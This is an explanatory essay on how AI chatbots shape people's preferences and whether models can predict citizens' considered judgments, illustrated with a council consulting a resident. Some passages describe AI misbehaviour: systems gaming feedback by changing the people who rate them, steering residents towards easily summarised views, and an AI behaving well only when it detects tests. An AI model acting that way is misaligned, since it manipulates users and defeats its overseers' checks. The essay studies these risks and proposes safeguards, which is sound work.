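She may well approve the summary anyway. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) asked people to write a paragraph giving their opinion and then edit an AI's version until they were satisfied. They preferred the AI's version in 63% of 4,503 cases. In just over half of those, they said it reflected their opinion better than their own paragraph. Some were probably right, since many people find it hard to write down what they think. But others may have liked the polish and not noticed a change in meaning. In the Moral Graph experiment, one participant's values card went through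 without the condition she had repeatedly asked for.

### Earlier ratings or later ones?

An AI that changes what people want also changes the standard for judging whether it did well. Suppose a reader rates news 6 out of 10 and gossip 4. An app shows her a lot of gossip, and she comes to rate it 9, while news stays at 6. Adding up her ratings for ten articles gives

| What the app shows | Total by her ratings at the start | Total by her ratings at the end |
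|---|---|---|
| Ten news articles | 60 | 60 |
| Ten pieces of gossip | 40 | 90 |

The app should show her news if it follows her earlier ratings and gossip if it follows her later ones. Both sets of ratings may be accurate records of what she liked at the time, so more careful measurement would not settle which to use.

Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe this problem formally. Researchers usually model an AI's decisions as a *Markov decision process*, in which each action changes the state of the world and a fixed reward function scores the result. Carroll and colleagues let the reward function change too. They write θ for the person's current way of judging and *s* for the state of the world. If the AI takes action *a*, the probability of what comes next is

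*T*(*s*′, *θ*′ | *s*, *θ*, *a*),

so a single action can change both the world and the person. The person before the change and the person after it can then give different scores to the same event.

Carroll and colleagues show that existing training methods implicitly favour one of these scores. In Kanwal and Tran's summary of the argument, methods that learn from demonstrations favour a person's earlier preferences, reinforcement learning from human feedback favours her judgments after the interaction, and recommendation systems favour whatever engages her now. A system trained on later judgments can score well by changing the person who makes them. If the council trained its chatbot to earn high marks for "Did this summary capture your view?", the chatbot could learn to move residents towards views that are easy to summarise.

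One cautious rule would allow the AI to act only if the result rated at least as high as doing nothing in every set of ratings, earlier or later. Suppose the reader normally reads four news articles for every piece of gossip. More gossip would make the mix worse by her earlier ratings, and less would make it worse by her later ones, so the only mix that passes is the one she already has. Kanwal and Tran object that such a rule would often require an AI to do nothing.

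### Governing influence instead of removing it

Kanwal and Tran think that an AI can't avoid influencing people's preferences, partly because asking about a preference already helps to form it. They propose *Constructive Alignment*, in which the AI tries to improve a person's well-being, as far as it can estimate it, within limits on how it may change her. They suggest five:

- Her immediate wants, goals and deeper values should not come into lasting conflict (*inner coherence*).
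- She should still approve of what happened when she looks back on it (*reflective endorsement*).
- Her preferences should not move too far or too fast, compared with how they would have developed otherwise (*bounded influence*).
- Her factual beliefs should not become less accurate (*epistemic integrity*).
- When the AI is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open (*empowerment under uncertainty*).

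Looking back is a weak test by itself, because the reader who now loves gossip will probably approve of having learned to love it. The limit on influence is there to catch such cases. If *θ*ₜ is her set of preferences at time *t*, the AI's influence at that moment is the distance between

the average *θ*ₜ with the AI and the average *θ*ₜ under a baseline.

This distance must stay below one limit at each moment, and its total over time must stay below another.

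Somebody has to choose the baseline, and the same chatbot could pass against one and fail against another. Ruth might otherwise have talked to a human interviewer, read a leaflet or not thought about the charge at all. Kanwal and Tran accept that the right comparison depends on the setting, and that a baseline of no intervention is a poor choice for someone whose existing preferences come from addiction or discrimination.

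Averaging can also hide a chatbot's influence. Ruth's view of the charge may depend on whether she reads about the asthmatic children or the night cleaners first. Suppose a chatbot picks the order at random, so that half the time she ends up 2 points in favour and half the time 2 points against. Her average is 0. If she would also have been at 0 without the chatbot, the formula gives an influence of zero, even though the chatbot's random choice of order determined her view. Developers could avoid this by measuring the distance for each possible conversation before averaging.

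Nobody can observe *θ*ₜ directly either, and Kanwal and Tran's method for setting limits is an untested sketch. But a developer who adopted it would at least have to state the baseline and the limits, so other people could argue about them.

### Do chatbots change minds the way deliberation does?

A deliberative poll is one possible baseline. DeliberationBench uses four of them, including America in One Room and the American part of Meta's forum on chatbots. Hewitt and colleagues took 65 proposals from these polls and asked 4,088 Americans to each rate the proposals on one topic. Most participants then discussed that topic with one of six models, such as GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4, while a control group talked to a chatbot about travel. The models had no instructions to persuade anyone. After about ten minutes, everyone rated the proposals again.

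About 44% of the people who discussed a policy topic with a chatbot said it had changed their views. The average shifts on the proposals correlated with the shifts in the original polls, so proposals that had gained support after deliberation also tended to gain it after a chat. The control group showed no such pattern, which suggests that the content of the discussion caused it. The six models had similar effects, even though people rated some as much more compelling than others.

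The gap between Democrats and Republicans narrowed by an average of 0.31 points in the deliberative polls, but after the chats it was 0.03 points wider, which is indistinguishable from no change. Opinions also became slightly more spread out, although the difference from the control group was not statistically significant. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the chatbots may have flattered people more than human opponents do, but they did not test this.

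The averages could match even if the gap between the parties does not. Suppose Democrats start at 8 and Republicans at 2. After a deliberative poll they are at 7 and 5, and after talking with chatbots they are at 9 and 3. The overall average rises from 5 to 6 both times, but the poll cuts the gap from 6 points to 2, while the chatbots leave it at 6. The correlation also ignores the size of the shifts, so it would be perfect even if a chatbot moved people three times as far as deliberation did on every proposal.

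Even a match in size and in the party gap would not show that the influence was legitimate. Residents might support the charge after questioning an engineer and hearing from the cleaners, or after a chatbot repeatedly told them that sensible people support it. Both groups could give identical ratings, but only the first would have reasons they could examine. The models may also have learned from the same kinds of expert sources that supplied the polls' briefing booklets. If so, a slant in those sources would make the models and the polls agree. Hewitt and colleagues recognise that different mechanisms can produce similar results, and that a chatbot might sometimes be right to move people in the opposite direction. They present the benchmark as a warning signal and advise against training models to match it.

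### A chatbot that mostly asks questions

The council's chatbot could influence Ruth less if it supplied no arguments. The reflection chatbot in the experiment by Li and colleagues had instructions to stay neutral and reply in two or three sentences. It helped people state their view, separate what they knew from what they assumed, and imagine how an opponent might reason. If they asked for facts, it told them to look these up.

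Li and colleagues scored the group discussions that followed on qualities such as how well people justified their claims and how respectfully they treated counterarguments. Groups that had reflected with the chatbot scored on average 0.31 standard deviations higher than groups that had watched an unrelated video, and 0.27 higher than groups whose members had reflected by writing alone. The first difference means that about 62% of the chatbot groups did better than the median video group. The benefit came from groups whose members disagreed.

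The same language model guided the reflection and did the scoring, so its scores may have favoured a style of argument it had encouraged. The team compared its scores with another model's and had people check 108 messages, which makes such a bias less likely.

The chatbot also prompted more people to reconsider. Before the discussion, 30.1% of chatbot users changed their rating, compared with 23.0% of those who wrote alone and 17.4% of those who watched the video. But by the end, average opinion in all three conditions had shifted against police facial recognition and Medicaid work requirements, and had changed little on public broadcasting. Li and colleagues take the similar amount of overall change across conditions as a sign that the chatbot did not systematically steer people.

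This is encouraging, but the test could have missed some steering. It compares directions from the start of the session to the end, so the group discussion could have cancelled out an earlier push from the chatbot. It also covers only three policies and uses averages, which would not reveal whether the chatbot made each person surer of what she already thought. Li and colleagues point out that the results don't apply to ordinary chatbots, because companies build those to answer questions.

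### Which safeguards work?

The council could start with a control group, by randomly choosing some residents to answer the same questions without the chatbot. If the chatbot users end up 8 points more favourable to the charge, the chatbot probably caused the difference. The council should compare the spread of answers as well as the averages, because a flattering chatbot could make supporters more favourable and opponents less favourable by equal amounts, leaving the average unchanged. A control group can't show which residents the chatbot influenced, or whether they had good reasons to change their minds.

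The council could copy Jakesch and colleagues and use chatbots with opposing leanings to test how easily residents' answers change. Suppose average support for the charge is 54 out of 100 without a chatbot, 62 with one that favours the charge and 50 with one that opposes it. The 12-point gap suggests that many residents have no firm view. The two chatbot groups average 56 rather than 54, so their effects don't cancel out and the council still needs the group without a chatbot. Secretly giving residents a slanted chatbot is also hard to justify outside a small trial. The council could instead tell Ruth that she will hear from both sides, and randomise which comes first.

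*User correction* may be weak protection against a bad summary, because the choice blindness experiments suggest that people who are only asked to click "approve" will miss many errors. The council could show Ruth her own sentences beside the summary and ask her what the summary leaves out. Asking for criticism worked well with the Habermas Machine, so it may help here too. The council could also plant an error in a few summaries to measure how well residents check them, as long as it corrected each error straight afterwards.

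*Asking people again months later* removes much of a chatbot's influence. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months after their conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. If Ruth still supports the charge half a year later, momentary pressure from the chatbot is less likely to be the reason. But the delay can't separate manipulation from learning, because people also forget good arguments, as participants in America in One Room may have done, and the influence that lasts isn't necessarily legitimate.

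The evidence on disclosure is mixed. In the experiments by Williams-Ceci and colleagues, some participants learned about the assistant's bias before writing and others afterwards. Neither warning reduced the shift in their attitudes, and Williams-Ceci says in Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* that this surprised the researchers. But *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) found that stressing how often an AI makes mistakes made people less likely to follow its wrong suggestions in medical tasks or pick up its biases. The type of question may explain the difference. Someone who expects errors in a medical recommendation can look for them, but Ruth has no correct answer to compare with a sentence about what she values.

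Disclosure may therefore do less to protect Ruth than to help other people check the council's work. If the council published the chatbot's instructions, its list of facts and which company made the model, opponents of the charge could run the same interviews with their own chatbot and see whether residents answered differently.

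## Could an AI predict people's considered judgments instead of asking them?

All these safeguards assume that the council will ask Ruth something. Steiner argued that a good enough AI wouldn't need to ask. Suppose a committee of residents is due to review an AI's traffic plan. Steiner wrote that the committee is a physical system, so an AI that is good at predicting physical systems can predict what the committee would say about the plan and treat that as feedback, which makes a meeting unnecessary if the prediction is accurate.

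Steiner added that this would leave less room for manipulation. An AI that needs real approval can get it by improving its plan or by manipulating the committee members, and chatbots are already good at changing minds. If the AI is instead judged by a prediction of what the members would say as they are now, it gains nothing by changing them. But the prediction also depends on the proposal, so the AI could still word the proposal to sway the simulated members, and no real member would be there to notice.

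Bridgers replied that people would still have to check the predictions. She accepted that they could do less after a successful check, but said they couldn't stop altogether, because values change and the system might drift. She also worried that an AI might recognise when people were testing it, and could then predict the committee's judgments faithfully during the tests but behave differently once deployed.

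### Predicting individuals

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, had an AI interview 1,052 Americans by voice for about two hours each. The participants also took surveys, and repeated them two weeks later. A language model then answered 150 questions from the General Social Survey as each person would. In the current version of the study, which uses Claude Opus 5.5, the shares of answers that matched were:

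| Source of the prediction | Match |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Model given demographic details | 60.4% |
| Model given the interview | 69.4% |
| Model given the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

The best-informed model did 92% as well as the people themselves. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) gives a figure of 85% for an earlier version. These figures make the model look better at predicting individuals than it is, because always guessing the most common answer does 75% as well. A fairer measure is how much of the gap the model closed between the score for that guess (59.3%) and the people's own score (79.5%), which is about two-thirds. That is still impressive, but the interviews did not help when people divided real money in economic games,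 where the model did about as well as predicting the average choice for everybody.

A *digital twin* is a model of one particular person. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, built twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions, then ran 19 new studies on both the people and their twins. Across 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share an article, the average correlation between a person's answer and the twin's was only 0.20. Twins built from all those answers came no closer to people's answers in the new studies than twins built from only 14 demographic facts, but they ranked people more accurately. Suppose Ruth rates her support for the charge at 2 out of 7 and her neighbour rates it at 4. Demographic twins might give 3 for both, while fuller twins might give 3 and 5. All four predictions are off by one point, but only the fuller twins correctly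 rank the neighbour as more supportive than Ruth.

Newer models and longer interviews may explain part of the difference between the two studies. The type of question probably matters too. The General Social Survey covers subjects such as religion, family and confidence in institutions, where a person's other answers make a given answer much easier to predict. Many of the twins were tested on situations their originals had not been asked about, and a committee reviewing an AI's proposal would often face situations that were new to its members in the same way.

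### Predicting averages

The council can estimate how many residents support the charge without predicting each resident's view correctly, because errors about individuals can cancel out. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports predictions of how different groups answer survey questions. On questions held back from training, about 4.5% of the predicted answers would have to change to match the real distribution. Using the national figure for every group would give 5.6%, so the model is only slightly more accurate.

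Errors don't cancel if they point in the same direction. Peng and colleagues found that the twins' average answer was typically about a third of a standard deviation away from the people's average. They note that this is roughly the error from asking ten people at random, so the council might do as well by phoning ten residents.

Deliberation is a kind of intervention, so it also matters whether models can predict the effects of interventions. According to *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, GPT-4 predicted 91% of the variation in average experimental effects, after an adjustment for measurement error. But a model can rank effects well and still misjudge their size. In five experiments that Park and colleagues simulated, the predicted effects correlated at 0.92 with the real ones but were typically about five times as large.

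### Choosing between lives

In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) asked a question closer to people's values. They showed GPT-5.4 and a broadly representative sample of Americans the same pairs of life stories, with details such as income and age at death varied at random, and asked which life they would prefer for themselves. The researchers questioned the model before publishing the human results, so it could not have learned the answers from them.

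Two people who saw the same pair of lives chose the same one 61% of the time. GPT-5.4 agreed with a randomly chosen person about 66% of the time, or 68% when it reasoned first. So the model's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did.

Part of the reason is that people answer inconsistently. When they saw the same pair again four weeks later, their two answers had a correlation of 0.49. If people answer at random a share *ε* of the time, their two answers are related only when neither is random, so

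(1 − *ε*)² = 0.49,

which makes *ε* about 0.30. Abdel Haq and colleagues estimate that without this noise, 80% of people would prefer one life in an average pair and 20% the other. They also estimate that GPT-5.4 identifies the majority's preference 86% to 92% of the time, though with a wide margin of error.

The model therefore seems able to predict roughly what a typical American wants, but its predictions are much less informative about Ruth. Giving it a person's age, family situation and answers to eight questions about their attitudes did not meaningfully improve its predictions. Even a model that always identified the majority's preference would be wrong about one person in five. When GPT-5.4 answered without reasoning, the order of the stories also affected its choices about five times as much as people's, and in the opposite direction.

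### Predicting a deliberative poll

None of these studies predicts what people think after deliberating, which is what Steiner's argument needs. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, tried to, using a 2017 deliberative poll on whether South Korea should resume building two nuclear reactors. For each of six language models, they created 498 simulated participants from real respondents' age, sex, province, occupation and party. The simulated participants read summaries of both sides' arguments and then debated in groups of six. Among those who took a side, the shares in favour of resuming construction were:

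| | At the start | After information | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0% | 59.3% | 59.2% |
| Six models (lowest to highest) | 28.7–89.0% | 34.0–63.3% | 30.6–49.1% |

The real panel favoured resuming construction, but all six simulations ended with a majority against it. Assuming that opinion would stay at 57% would have been only 2.2 points out. But Hewitt and colleagues note that large net changes are not uncommon in deliberative polls, so that assumption would fail elsewhere. Individual opinions can also change a lot while the average stays steady. *Beyond Polarization* (2026), an analysis of three large deliberative polling events, found that participants changed places relative to one another instead of all shifting together.

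In the team's other experiments, seeing other participants' arguments made little difference to where the simulated participants ended up. In five of the six models, their average final position was nearly the same when they couldn't see what anyone else had written, so those arguments explained little of the overall change. The debates still looked convincing, with participants giving reasons for both sides, responding to each other and often changing position.

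The test was hard because the models had five facts about each person, while the real panel spent three days with experts and moderators. Simulations based on two-hour interviews might do better, and someone should test them against a real deliberative poll.

Jang and colleagues suggest that simulated debates may be more useful for finding arguments than for predicting opinion, and people have begun to use simulated stakeholders this way. In *The Empty Chair*, Fulay, Dimitrakopoulou and Roy (2025) used language models to raise missing perspectives in a student assembly. *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks to Support Ideation* (2026) describes simulated stakeholders that suggest possible harms from AI. If a simulated night cleaner mentions the lack of buses, the council can check whether there are any, even if the simulation is unlike a real cleaner.

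Accuracy matters more when a chatbot presents simulated views as the public's. *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation* (Kraiczy, Milli and colleagues, 2026) studies a method in which a chatbot consults simulated people before answering a contentious question. The chatbot might keep 1,000 simulations and choose ten for each question, so that a like-minded group making up 30% of the population has a claim to three of the ten places. How well this represents real people depends on how closely the simulations resemble them, but the experiments measured only how well the chosen simulations represented the other simulations.

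### What should a prediction match?

Suppose 60% of residents support the charge when the council's form mentions exhaust fumes, and 40% when it mentions household bills. If they all thought it over carefully for a month, 52% would support it, but nobody can observe this figure. The council has two models to choose from:

| | Fumes form | Bills form | Average error against the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
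| Residents' answers | 60% | 40% | – |
| Model A | 60% | 40% | 0 points |
| Model B | 52% | 52% | 10 points |

The council wants Model B, but if it tests both models against its surveys, it will pick Model A, because Model A has also learned the framing effect. Abdel Haq and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem in their own study, where they can't yet be certain whether language models recover people's preferences or copy their biases.

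The council could test Steiner's proposal by predicting the verdicts of several real committees, then letting them meet and comparing the results. But if a committee's reading list affects its verdict, a perfect prediction will include that effect. Steiner wanted an AI to learn values that are robust to such influences, so he would need more than the committee's verdict. Predictions of idealised values can't be checked this way, because no actual person or committee has expressed those values.

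One big advantage of accurate prediction over a meeting is that it could test whether the order in which people read the evidence affects their conclusions. Ruth read about the asthmatic children before she read about the night cleaners, and nobody can rerun that month. A good model could simulate both orders and show how far her conclusions differ. If they did differ, the council still wouldn't know which to prefer.

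### Using predictions for some decisions

The council could use predictions for routine decisions, such as where to put bicycle racks, and ask people about new or contested ones. *Fake Plastic Voters* (Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues, 2026) similarly offers political parties a matrix for deciding when to move from simulated focus groups to partly or fully human ones.

The model can't reliably identify which decisions are contested. Jang and colleagues asked simulated Koreans whether the government should prioritise flexible work for parents or higher parental-leave benefits. Nearly all of them chose flexible work, compared with 61% of real people. A council that relied on this model would have treated a divisive question as settled. Counting the objections it receives, or letting residents request a human panel, would be a better way for a council to find contested decisions.

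It should also send some routine decisions to people at random. If the model can't tell which decisions will be checked, it can't behave well on those alone. Suppose the council makes 1,000 such decisions a year and a residents' panel reviews 50 of them. The panel is almost certain to see at least one mistake if the model gets one in ten wrong, but the chance drops to about 39% if it gets one in a hundred wrong, so rare mistakes could go unnoticed for years.

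For surveys, the council can use a random sample of real answers to correct the predictions. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) discusses methods of this kind, which in their simplest form use

average prediction for everyone + average of (real answer − prediction) in the sample.

Suppose the model predicts 62% support across the city. Among 200 randomly chosen residents, it predicts 61%, but interviews find 52%. Subtracting this 9-point error from the citywide prediction gives a corrected estimate of 53%. This removes the model's average bias, but may not greatly reduce the number of interviews needed. If *r* is the correlation between predictions and real answers, weighting the predictions optimally reduces the estimate's variance by a fraction *r*², compared with using interviews alone. With the digital twins' correlation of 0.20, the reduction is 4%, so 200 interviews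 would be about as precise as 208 without predictions. With a correlation of 0.7, they would be about as precise as 390.

### Would people still be entitled to take part?

Even if the predictions were perfect, the council might still owe residents a say. We would still hold an election if pollsters could forecast the result correctly. Voting gives Ruth a share in the decision, while forecasting her vote leaves the decision to whoever uses the forecast. A surgeon who is certain that a patient would agree to an operation should still ask her. *Justice After Identity* (2026) argues that an AI can organise and compare perspectives, but that the people affected must be able to correct how it represents them, contest how much weight it gives them, and participate in the institutions that act on its recommendations.

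Taking part may also matter to Ruth for its own sake. If people partly create their values by reflecting, a correct prediction of what she would conclude doesn't replace her own reflection. With only the prediction, she could explain the charge to the cleaners no better than if she had deferred to a philosopher.

But a panel of 500 in a city of 500,000 would leave out 99.9% of residents anyway, and few people want a say on every bicycle rack, so residents can't plausibly be entitled to attend every meeting. A more reasonable claim is that they should decide, directly or through their elected councillors, which decisions the council may base on predictions, and should have the power to send any of those decisions back to a human panel, even if they never use it.

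The power does little good if people trust the predictions too readily. *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026) warns that people who help design an AI agent to represent their preferences may trust it too much as a result. If the council wants Ruth to correct its prediction of her view, it should ask for her view before showing her the prediction, since people often defend opinions that others have attributed to them.
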